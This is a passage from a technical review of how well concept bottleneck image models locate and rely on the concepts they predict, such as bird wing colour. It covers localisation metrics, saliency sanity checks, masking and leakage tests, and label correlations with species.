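If the averages for birds described one typical image, the label-free CBM would have highlighted an area about 0.7 times the size of the box, and the new model about 1.2 times. Compact IoU would have fallen from about 0.53 to 0.42, so much of the gain in coverage and inclusion on birds may come from larger highlighted areas. For photographs of cars, the same calculation gives a rise from about 0.36 to 0.42, so the improvement there looks more reliable.

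When a method finds its own concepts, someone also has to choose how to match them to annotated parts. *CFM* (2026), a vision model with language-aligned concepts, takes the highest IoU of any concept for each part in each image, then averages these values. With thousands of concepts, one may fit the wing by chance, and a different one may do so in the next image. *CFM* adds a stricter consistency score that averages each concept's IoU over images before picking the best one.

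### The early studies of bird models

Margeloiu and colleagues published the first evidence in 2021, without scoring location. They looked at maps for "wing pattern", "leg colour" and "bill shape". "Wing pattern" is a set of separate outputs (solid, spotted, striped), so they averaged the maps for those outputs. The wing maps spread over the whole bird. Wrong predictions can't explain the spread, because the maps came from training images on which both of their models predicted the displayed concepts correctly. Joint training can't be the only cause either, because the spread also appeared in the independently trained model, whose concept predictor never receives the class error. But a handful of pictures can't show how often this happens.

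Margeloiu and colleagues did quantify a different comparison, of how much each concept matters to the class. Their reference was a label predictor that receives the true concept labels. On CUB, concept importance in the sequential model matched the reference with an $R^2$ of 0.47 (1 is a perfect match), and in the joint model with 0.24. Between the sequential and joint models, $R^2$ was only 0.07. They concluded that the concept scores stand in for information about the class. That may be right, but many bird attributes occur together, so a linear predictor can make much the same predictions with quite different weights. We would expect a low $R^2$ in that case too.

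Two years later, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* used a "distance pointing game", which averages the distance from the brightest pixel of a concept map to the keypoint of the right body part. With LRP, the average was around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. A pixel picked at random lies on average 114 pixels from the centre of such an image, so for a body part near the middle, the brightest LRP pixel was barely more informative than a random guess.

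Integrated gradients missed by about a third more than LRP on the same network, while the plain gradient did about as well as LRP. The paper's explanation is that integrated gradients assigns relevance pixel by pixel, while LRP groups it into regions, which filters out stray bright pixels. Such noise particularly affects a peak-based score, because one stray pixel can determine the result.

The LRP maps spread over the whole bird, and the eye stood out most often, with either strongly positive or strongly negative relevance. Concepts with similar scores had similar maps. For a Bewick's wren, the maps for a brown crown and for pointed wings looked alike, which suggests that the network was using the same features for both.

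The first benchmark came in 2024. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, cropped every CUB photograph to the bird and resized it, so that small birds would not distort the result. They found the peak of each concept map, drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it, and checked whether the annotated body part lay inside. For each concept $c$, let $n_c$ be the number of images that have the concept, and $h_c$ the number of those in which the box contains the part. The concept trustworthiness score is the average hit rate over all $C$ concepts,

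$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{h_c}{n_c},$$

which gives every concept equal weight, however rare it is. Huang and colleagues applied the score to four existing types of CBM on eight pretrained networks. Five were convolutional, and three were transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across them. The maps came from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that did best in their comparison of such methods.

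| Score in % (lowest to highest) | Five convolutional networks | Three transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | 18.9–26.2 | 11.7–13.7 |
| Hard CBM (yes-or-no concept scores) | 20.6–28.1 | 10.4–15.8 |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3 | 12.0–18.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4 | 10.7–16.2 |

A model's accuracy did not indicate how well it located concepts. The most accurate of the eight original CBMs identified 81.5% of species correctly but had the lowest trustworthiness score, 11.7%.

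Huang and colleagues give no random baseline, but we can estimate one. If the resized crops were 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for these networks, a 90-pixel box would cover 16% of the image, so a peak placed at random would hit a keypoint at most 16% of the time. The convolutional networks beat that figure, most of them by a modest margin, while nearly all the transformer scores are at or below it. The transformers may ignore the body parts, or Grad-CAM++ may not work well on transformers, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

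Huang and colleagues' proposed prototype network reached 42.4% to 70.5%. But its maps come from its own prototypes, not from Grad-CAM++, so part of the difference may be due to how the maps were made.

All of these results are averages over body parts, which can hide a systematic error. A map that always peaks on the head scores well on head concepts and badly on the rest, but its average only looks mediocre. Saralajew and colleagues therefore broke their localisation results down by body part and found that the wing, tail and body scores relied on the head.

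### Three metrics for post-hoc CBMs

Besides locating a concept in the wrong part of the picture, a model may give its highest importance to a concept that isn't there at all. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) proposes separate metrics for global importance, existence and location. It tests all three on a post-hoc CBM for CUB, rebuilt from a ResNet-18 with 100 positive and 100 negative images for each concept vector. The rebuilt model classified 59.1% of birds correctly, compared with 75.4% for the same network without a bottleneck.

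Their maps are unusually direct. The network averages each feature map $A^k$ over the image and then projects the $d$ averages onto the concept vector $c_j$. Aysel and colleagues skip the averaging and apply the vector at every position:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} c_{jk}A^k.$$

Because averaging is linear, the mean of $F_j$ over the grid, multiplied by $d$, equals the concept's projection. The map therefore divides the concept score exactly among positions. Before clipping, a Grad-CAM map of the same score would differ only by a constant factor. Neither map can show which pixels influenced each cell.

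The concept global importance metric scores each concept for the model as a whole. The score is the cosine similarity between the 200 weights $\theta_{jk}$ that link the concept to the species and the annotated values $V_{jk}$, which give the extent to which each species has the concept. A second version replaces the weights with the average projection over the correctly classified test images of each species, and a third uses the product of the two. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. In the first version, scores ranged from 0.64 for a solid tail pattern to −0.63 for black eyes, and several other concepts scored below zero.

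Aysel and colleagues read the low values as a sign that the explanations are unreliable, but this metric can change when the model's predictions do not. Adding the same number to the weights of "black eye" for all 200 species moves every class score for a given image by the same amount, so no prediction changes. But since most birds have black eyes, a large enough number would push the cosine similarity from −0.63 to nearly 1. The average projections for "black eye" did match the annotations well, at 0.82. Subtracting the mean over species first, as a correlation does, would remove the problem for the first two versions.

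The concept existence metric is the share of the top $l$ concepts that are actually present in an image, where concepts are ranked by their contribution to the predicted class, $\theta_{jk}\hat{c}_j$. The top concept was present in 49.3% of all test images and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. When the top five concepts were counted, the shares present were 41.2% and 45.8%. In one photograph of an American redstart, the top concept was a white throat, although the bird's throat is black.

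Ranking by the projection alone changes the result greatly, with the top concept present in 84.3% of images. So the concept the model detects most strongly is usually present, and the mismatch arises mainly when the class weights are included. Some of the mismatch may be harmless. If the projection and the weight are both negative, for example, the lack of a white throat counts in favour of the species, yet the metric records a failure. But a user who sees "white throat" at the top of the list will still be misled unless the display also shows the sign.

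The concept location metric measures whether the highlighted area contains the keypoint of the right body part. Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts to 12 body parts and left out those about overall size, shape or colour. They highlighted the brightest twelfth of the image, roughly the size of one part, then repeated the test with a quarter and with half. A randomly placed area of the same size provides the missing baseline.

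| Highlighted share of the image | Random area | Most important concept | Top five concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 8.3% | 13.3% | 12.9% |
| One quarter | 25.0% | 33.4% | 31.8% |
| One half | 50.0% | 59.0% | 53.9% |

The maps scored only 4 to 9 points higher than the random area, and even that margin may not reflect any knowledge of body parts. All the keypoints lie on the bird, so a map that highlighted the bird without singling out the right part would also beat a random area. Individual maps fit this reading. For example, one for a grey leg covered a nuthatch's entire body, and one for a blue crown was brightest around the leg.

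Huang and colleagues had found that post-hoc CBMs located concepts best among the existing types, scoring 34.1% on the same kind of network. The two results are hard to compare because Huang and colleagues cropped the images to the bird and their post-hoc CBM was far more accurate, at 77.3%.

Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful an explanation is, and they call the match between concepts and keypoints a best guess. They also warn that researchers could end up tuning models to the one dataset that has the necessary annotations.

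### One score for a whole dataset

The same scores can serve to compare many networks at once. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average a per-image score $A_i$ over all $N$ images of a dataset,

$$\mathrm{EA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is either the IoU or the result of the pointing game, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. They report this number next to accuracy, as a measure of how often a network decides for reasons a person would accept. Their maps explain the final class, but the average works in the same way for a concept map and its region. Huang and colleagues' score is an average of this kind, taken concept by concept.

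In a controlled test, Bang and colleagues added a coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. During training, the colour always matched the digit for one network and was random for the other. On test images where the colour still matched, the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 99.6% and 98.1%. In the pointing game, the map's brightest pixel lay on the digit in 4.8% of images for the first network and 69.9% for the second. For the first network, it lay in the square in 93.7% of images. Because the right answer was known in advance, this test is the best evidence that an averaged overlap score can detect a real fault.

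The results for faces were less clear. Bang and colleagues trained one network to recognise smiles on photographs in which hair colour was strongly linked to smiling, and another on balanced photographs. With the mouth as the region, the biased network never scored a hit, despite an accuracy of 93.6%, but the balanced network's hit rate was only 26.3%. The balanced network's maps also covered the cheeks and eyes, which are good evidence of a smile too, so a low score can mean that the annotator drew the region too narrowly. In a further test, three networks with the same training set-up and an accuracy of 92% to 93% differed sharply in where their maps peaked. One network's maps peaked on the mouth in 84% of images, another's peaked on the nose in 54%, and the third's peaks were divided between the two.

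Bang and colleagues then scored 195 ImageNet classifiers. IoU and the pointing game ranked them in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90), so choosing between the two hardly affects how networks compare. IoU depended heavily on the saliency method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they could apply to 150 of the networks. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks with plain gradients, but their gradient maps consist of rectangular patches, and Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two families directly. The same caution applies to the low transformer scores in the benchmark of Huang and colleagues.

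### What a high score leaves open

A concept score can have high overlap and still be local but not grounded. Jeon and colleagues annotated body parts instead of single concepts, so "striped blue wing" and "solid yellow wing" share one region. A network that confused the two could still get a perfect overlap score. Bang and colleagues found ImageNet classifiers with high alignment and low accuracy. They suggest a similar cause, that a network may rely on the apple's pixels but respond only to their redness because all the apples in its training data were red.

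A good map does not establish that the concept affects the class. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raised the mean IoU of its object maps on ImageNet from 57.1% to 60.2%, but adds that accurate segmentation is not enough to make a CBM reliable. Even with a perfect map, the label predictor could give the concept no weight, or most of the information used to predict the class could bypass the concepts.

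The score also depends on the saliency method, and a method that only traces the bird's outline will get good coverage for large parts. A useful control is to score the "red wing" map against the head and tail regions too. If it scores equally well on all three, the map highlights the whole bird rather than the wing specifically. Even a map that passes this control is only an estimate of what the network relies on, so Jeon and colleagues, in addition to scoring overlap, blank out the concept's box and measure the change in the concept score.

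## Do concept scores change when the concept itself is removed from the image?

In the standard bird models, concept scores do change when the concept is removed, but they change almost as much when an unrelated part of the bird is covered. When Raman and colleagues blacked out the body part that a concept describes, a CBM's concept scores moved by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they blacked out a different part, the scores moved by 0.107. This test alters the image and reruns the network, so it avoids relying on saliency methods, some popular ones of which respond less to the network than their users assumed.

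### Maps that survive a scrambled network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two checks that need no annotated regions. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map after each layer. The second trains the same kind of network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the map stays the same in either check, it can't reflect what the network has learned.

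Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

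When the integrated gradients maps kept their signs, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the shape of a junco was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. This is because the method's formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so the map retains some of the image's structure.

This weakens some of the early evidence about concept maps. Margeloiu and colleagues used integrated gradients for the wing maps that spread over the whole bird, so part of that spread may come from the photograph. But they also mapped "leg colour" with the plain gradient and with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and those maps missed the leg too. The plain gradient passes the checks, so the misses are harder to blame on the method. They did, however, doubt that existing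 saliency methods suit concept bottlenecks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later criticised the randomisation checks in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared the checks with a test that replaces image patches with blurred ones and records how the prediction changes. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on the blurring test, but did worse on the randomisation checks.

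Part of the explanation is the similarity measure. Many studies compare the two maps $A$ and $B$ with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so they count as very different and pass with the best possible score. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass.

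Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same after the scrambling. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in the map. This argument applies only to networks whose lower layers are intact, so it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation stayed the same when all the layers were random.

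*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task. Each image in its experiment contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network than for a trained one.

Recent work still uses randomisation, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces SSIM with rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation as one of several diagnostics. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, the correlation between the maps from before and after the classifier's weights were randomised was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation dropped below 0.35 only when earlier layers were randomised too. Yet its maps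 peaked on the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's. The check used only 40 images, but it shows how a method can score better on location while depending less on what the network learned.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still produce uninformative maps.

### Three ways to disturb a concept score

Raman and colleagues proposed three metrics that don't use saliency maps. Each metric alters the input in a different way and measures how much the score of concept $j$ changes. As before, $g$ is the concept predictor and $k$ is the number of concepts. $L_j(x)$ is the concept region of $j$ in image $x$.

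Locality leakage allows any change outside the concept region, however strange the result looks:

$$h_{\text{leak}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\,:\,x'=x \text{ on } L_j(x)} \big|g(x')_j - g(x)_j\big|.$$

They searched for the worst change using projected gradient descent, which adjusts the outside pixels step by step in whichever direction moves the score most. The name is easy to confuse with "concept leakage", which usually means a different problem, class information hidden in concept scores.

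Locality intervention uses only real images. It replaces $x$ with another image $x^{(l)}$ from the dataset that has the same true value for the concept, and again takes the worst case:

$$h_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x^{(l)}\,:\,c_j^{(l)}=c_j} \big|g(x^{(l)})_j - g(x)_j\big|.$$

Locality masking averages the covering test over all concepts. With $M(x,j)$ again as the image in which the region of $j$ is covered, and $S_j$ as the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with it, the relevant and irrelevant versions are

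$$h_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\big|g(M(x,j))_j - g(x)_j\big|, \qquad h_{\text{irr}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{j'\in S_j}\big|g(M(x,j'))_j - g(x)_j\big|.$$

A local concept predictor should have a high $h_{\text{rel}}$ and a low $h_{\text{irr}}$. Leakage and intervention should both be low.

The intervention metric is the weakest test of locality because it doesn't hold the concept region fixed. Another bird with a red wing has different wing pixels, so even a score that depends only on the wing can change. But a network that always inferred wing colour correctly and confidently from the head would get a nearly perfect result. The metric therefore measures how consistent the scores are across images more than which part of the image they depend on.

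### Shapes with no shortcuts

For a controlled test, Raman and colleagues drew images with one, two, four or eight locations, each holding either a triangle or a square. Every location has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes are independent of each other, so looking at one doesn't help a network classify another. The team trained convolutional concept predictors with three to seven layers on 256 or 1,024 images, and all the predictors reached perfect accuracy.

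Leakage was at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 for all seven-layer networks. Deeper networks also have more parameters and a larger receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one unit. When Raman and colleagues held either constant, the seven-layer networks still had a leakage of 1.0, so they attribute the increase to depth. The pattern didn't hold for fully connected networks, where width seemed to matter more, though those results varied a lot between runs.

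Changes to training did little to reduce leakage. Networks trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) or more had perfect accuracy and a leakage of at least 0.9. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced leakage to 0.5 but lowered accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training objective, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9. Two older measures, which test how much the concept scores reveal about other concepts, barely differed between shallow and deep networks. They compare scores with labels and never alter the image, so they can't detect this kind of dependence.

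### Why leakage can be total when masking looks fine

The seven-layer CBM had the worst possible leakage, 1.000, yet it passed the masking test easily. Hiding the relevant shape changed its scores by 0.500, compared with 0.052 for an unrelated shape. Raman and colleagues don't explain the contrast, but an example with invented weights shows how it can arise.

Suppose the logit for "the left shape is a square" is 4 when a square is there and 0 when black covers it. Suppose also that 1,000 pixels elsewhere each have a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and that any pixel value can change by up to 1.

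| Change to the image | New logit | New score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.982 | – |
| Each outside pixel moved in the worst direction | −6 | 0.002 | 0.980 |
| A patch of 250 outside pixels covered | about 3.84 | 0.979 | 0.003 |
| The square covered | 0 | 0.500 | 0.482 |

An attack chooses changes to the image so that the effects of all the tiny weights add up to 10. A black patch isn't chosen to match the weights, so the positive and negative effects mostly cancel and leave roughly $0.01\sqrt{250}$, or 0.16. High leakage therefore shows that some pattern outside the region can overturn the score, but not that the network relies on the outside in ordinary images. Raman and colleagues also tried attacks with a penalty for straying from the original image. Larger penalties reduced the average leakage, but leakage was still near 1 for some images that had changed only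 slightly.

The relevant figure of 0.500 is what a perfectly local predictor would get here. Say the network gives "is square" some fixed score $p$ at a blacked-out location. If half the images have a square there and half a triangle, and the original scores were close to 1 and 0, the average change is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,p = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever the value of $p$.

On the same dataset, two newer designs look more local than the plain CBM when judged by leakage, but far less local when judged by masking. The CEM had a leakage of 0.724, and its scores moved by 0.380 under relevant masks and 0.355 under irrelevant ones. A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), which represents each concept as a distribution over vectors to express uncertainty, had a leakage of 0.635 and masking figures of 0.384 and 0.329. Raman and colleagues recommend such models partly because of their lower leakage.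 They don't discuss the synthetic masking figures, and their table's caption describes that test as left out, so someone should repeat it before relying on either result.

### Birds and everyday scenes

On CUB, Raman and colleagues covered everything within 0.3 image widths of a part's centre, except pixels closer to another part. Their other photo dataset, COCO, shows everyday scenes with boxes around the objects. They used ten kinds of object as concepts, such as "bowl" and "spoon", and covered their boxes.

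| Dataset and model | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For all four bird models, masking the part a concept describes has no clearly different effect on the concept's score from masking an unrelated part. In one example, covering a bird's tail didn't change the prediction for tail colour. The CBM for COCO does better, since its scores change 1.5 times as much when the relevant object is hidden as when an unrelated one is, but hiding an unrelated object still changes them considerably.

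The low absolute values are weaker evidence than they seem, because most bird concepts are absent from any one bird, and a concept that the network already scores near 0 has little room to fall. If a bird had 28 of the 112 concepts and covering the right part took each of their scores from 1 to 0, the average change would be only 0.25. Comparing the columns avoids this problem because both average over the same concepts. On COCO, the ratio between the columns is larger for the ProbCBM than for the CBM (3 against 1.5), but the difference is smaller (0.016 against 0.049). Raman and colleagues describe the ProbCBM's gap as larger, which is true only of the ratio.

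If a concept score barely changes when the relevant part is masked, the rest of the image was enough to keep the score up, but the network may still use the part. For example, a "red wing" score might be high if either the wing or the head looks right. Masking only one of them would then leave the score unchanged, even though the network uses both. Raman and colleagues point out that the tail is hidden in some CUB photographs, so a network that has to predict its colour must get the answer from elsewhere.

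More varied training data made the scores more consistent. When the training images covered half of the concept combinations, locality intervention fell to 0.06 for the eight-shape images and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. This fits a theorem in the same paper that a model can predict a concept accurately without the concept's region when concepts are strongly correlated.

### Masking the image with its own map

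Another family of tests starts from a saliency map and asks whether the highlighted pixels are enough to keep the score. The map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is multiplied by the image, so bright areas survive and dark areas fade to black. Let $s_i$ be the score for the full image $i$ and $o_i$ the score for the masked one. Three common summaries over $N$ images are

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\max(0,\,s_i-o_i)}{s_i}, \qquad \text{average increase} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[o_i>s_i],$$

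$$\text{average gain} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\max(0,\,o_i-s_i)}{1-s_i}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A good map has a low average drop and a high average increase and gain. For example, suppose one image's score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 under the mask and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The drops are 25% and 0%, so the average drop is 12.5%. One of the two scores rose, so the average increase is 50%. The second image gains 0.2 out of a possible 0.5, or 40%, and the first gains nothing, so the average gain is 20%.

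Average drop alone favors large maps, because a map that is bright everywhere leaves the image unchanged and has a drop of zero. Its increase and gain are also zero, so papers should report all three. For concept scores, dividing by $s_i$ can also exaggerate small changes, since an absent concept whose score falls from 0.01 to 0 counts as a drop of 100%. It therefore makes sense to include only concepts the network predicts as present.

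These scores test faithfulness, not grounding, so a map would do well if it correctly showed that the "red wing" score depends on the head. To test grounding the same way, one can replace the map with an annotated mask of the wing and hide everything else. If the "red wing" score stays high, the wing is sufficient for it, which covering only the wing can't show.

### When the altered picture looks like nothing in the training data

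In all of these tests, a score may change because the altered image is unusual rather than because the concept is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on such tests for this reason, and Binder and colleagues likewise describe occluded images as outliers.

The most useful control is a mask of the same size and shape placed elsewhere, either at random or over an unrelated part. If a patch's unnatural look adds the same amount to every change in score, subtracting the change under the unrelated mask from the change under the relevant one removes it. The effects may not be additive when a score is close to 0 or 1. But the patch's unnatural look can't easily explain the bird results, since a score that truly depended on the tail should change more when a patch covers the tail than when the same patch is elsewhere. The control in Raman and colleagues is imperfect because they trimmed each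 disc at the neighbouring parts, so the covered areas differ in size. They also varied the mask radius for tail colour and tail shape from 1% to 30% of the image width. Larger masks changed the scores more, but even the largest didn't change confident predictions much.

The choice of what fills the masked area matters too. Raman and colleagues repeated the bird test with the average pixel value of the training set instead of black, and again covering the relevant part had no special effect. Covering the belly, for instance, moved the scores for the back by 0.10. Binder and colleagues filled their patches from a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the result closer to a natural photograph. But blurring doesn't remove colour concepts, since a blurred red wing is still red, and a black patch on a crow may pass for a black wing. A mask cut exactly to the outline of a beak would leave its shape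 visible. A careful test of bird concepts therefore needs more than one filling, and masks that don't follow the outline of the part.

Changing the concept instead of hiding it avoids the patch. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make photorealistic birds with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Prompting for such a bird often produced an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two pictures together, one of a blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown, and tied them closely in the early steps so that the crown carried over. They made 500 images for each combination and kept the 50 in which another model gave the new attribute the highest confidence. People then checked a sample for every attribute. The final set has 38,400 images of 33 species.

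The CBM in their main example still predicted a blue crown, along with exactly the other concepts it had learned for blue jays. Bader and colleagues report that CBMs trained on class-level or instance-level labels, and leading vision-language models, could not reliably detect the substituted attributes. They conclude that the models infer the concepts from the species. The use of generated pictures seems unlikely to explain the errors, because a separate bird classifier had recognised all 33 species without error in ordinary generated pictures. Unfamiliar images would also probably cause scattered mistakes, whereas the blue jay's usual list suggests that the network recognised the species and predicted the concepts that normally go with it.

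### An audit of retinal concepts

Most of this evidence comes from images of birds. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to photographs of the retina, using lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) as concepts. It tested two models that are not CBMs. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, and the other, a vision-language model, answered a fixed prompt about the three concepts.

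They divided each image into about seven areas, blacked out 50 different combinations of them, and recorded how much each concept response changed. They then trained a small model to predict these changes from which areas were blacked out, giving more weight to masked images that were closer to the original. The model fitted well for MedSAM, with an average $R^2$ of 0.85, and less well for the vision-language model, at 0.51. A good fit shows that the response to masking is predictable, but not that the response depends on the concept's own area, since a lesion score that depended entirely on the optic disc would also be predictable.

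Their faithfulness measure addresses the question more directly. It is the correlation between how much a mask affects a concept's evidence and how much the response changes. Under one of their two weightings, this correlation was statistically significant for 7 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and concept, where chance alone would produce about one. Four of the seven were for the vision-language model's blood vessel scores, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.71.

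Mollapour and colleagues also pasted a date or a hospital logo onto the images, which shouldn't affect any of the concepts. Adding a date barely changed MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc, which overlapped with the originals by 0.96 to 0.98. Adding the logo changed its explanations for blood vessels much more, and the overlap was only 0.25 to 0.43.

The procedure is sensible and would work on a CBM, but the evidence from it is thin so far. It covers 40 images, and Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that black areas can create unrealistic retinas. Some of their figures for the vision-language model's accuracy in locating concepts are also identical to figures they give elsewhere for $R^2$, which suggests a copying error. The vessel result has another possible explanation. Vessels run across most of the retina, so a mask that hides more of them usually hides more of the image, and the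 response may simply depend on how much of the image is black. The study doesn't compare masks of equal area, which would separate the two explanations.

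## Why can a model get a concept right from the wrong features?

Training rewards a concept predictor for correct scores, whichever pixels they come from. If birds with grey wings usually have grey backs, a network can predict "grey wing" correctly using pixels from the back. Class-level labels make this easier, because a network that can identify the species can infer every concept from it. The network's design also limits which parts of the image can affect a score.

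### One concept can give away another

Raman and colleagues describe a set of fruit photographs that contains cherries but no strawberries. In it, "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always go together, so the labels give a network no way to tell the two concepts apart. Their Theorem 6.1 covers weaker correlations. Suppose a network already predicts some concepts without error and has to predict another one, $c_j$. It has $s$ clues of the form "if $c_i$ has the value $r$, then $c_j$ has the value $q$", where $c_i$ is one of the known concepts. Every clue satisfies

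$$P(c_j = q \mid c_i = r) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad P(c_i = r)\ge\beta,$$

so it applies to at least a share $\beta$ of the images and is wrong in at most a share $\alpha$ of those. Then there is a predictor that uses only the known concepts and has an error rate of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The proof constructs this predictor. It goes through the clues in order, follows the first one that applies, and guesses "absent" if none does. The term $\alpha$ allows for clues that mislead, and $(1-\beta)^s$ for images to which no clue applies. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the bound falls quickly as clues are added:

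| Number of clues | Images with no clue, at most | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

With ten clues, the predictor would be right at least 92% of the time without ever checking for the concept itself.

However, the proof relies on two assumptions missing from the theorem's statement. It multiplies the probabilities that the individual clues don't apply, which is correct only if the known concepts are independent. It also assumes that a clue is no less reliable when the earlier clues don't apply. Bird attributes are far from independent, and ten concepts that always occur together provide no more information than one. Suppose all ten are present in the same 30% of images, and $c_j$ is present in 95% of those images and in half of the rest. The best predictor based on the ten concepts is then wrong for $0.3\times0.05+0.7\times0.5$,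 or 36.5%, of images, although the theorem's upper bound is 8%.

If the known concepts are independent, the bound holds but means little. If each clue applies to 30% of images and is wrong in 5% of those, two clues can be wrong in at most 3% of images between them. But two independent clues would both apply to 9% of images, and if they pointed to opposite values of $c_j$, one of them would be wrong in every such image. All the clues in the example must therefore point to the same value, and a predictor that gives this value for every image meets the same bound.

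The theorem weakly supports the idea that correlations let a network predict a concept without using the concept's region. But neither the cherry example nor the case of a dataset in which species determines every label depends on the theorem.

### Labels that follow from the species

Under class-level labels, each bird species has a fixed list of 112 concept labels. Saralajew and colleagues, who audited the sources of bird CBMs' accuracy, point out that a network can therefore reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its list. Koh and colleagues tested their CBM only on species it had been trained on. Bader and colleagues note that such a test can't distinguish memorised lists from real detection of the concepts.

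In the audit, class-level labels from the species' lists match instance-level labels for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% among the 55% of pairs that the annotator marked as definite, so doubtful annotations aren't the main reason for the mismatch. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the species' list marks as absent. This can happen when the sexes differ in plumage and the majority vote removes the rarer form. In the rest, the list marks the concept as present but the annotator didn't see it, often because the part was hidden.

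A predictor that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% against class-level labels. The standard CBM and the CEM in the audit both scored about 95%. When Saralajew and colleagues scored the same models against the instance-level labels, accuracy fell to 81%. Some of the disagreements are annotators' mistakes, so a perfect observer might do somewhat better than 82%, but probably couldn't reach 95% without using the species.

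The CEM's concept scores also look as if they were looked up by species. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores to yes or no and compared them with the concept lists of all 200 species. On average, the rounded scores differed from the closest list in only 3.9 of the 112 concepts, and that list belonged to the correct species for 70.5% of the photographs.

Training on instance-level labels doesn't fully remove this tendency. The CBM and CEM trained that way matched 80% of the instance-level labels but 84% of the class-level labels, which were not used in training. The models may have averaged out the annotators' errors or inferred what is typical of the species.

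In the audit, Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the concepts alone identify a species. They trained classifiers on the true instance-level labels, without images, and the best one, a small neural network, named the right species in 37.5% of cases. They left out class-level labels because each list belongs to a single species and would therefore identify it. The 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, since the labels are noisy and yes-or-no labels omit shades of colour that a photograph can show. But the CBM and CEM reached 58% and 68% when trained on instance-level labels, and 73% and 77% with class-level labels, so much of their accuracy must come from something other than the annotated concepts.

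### Which design choices let species information in

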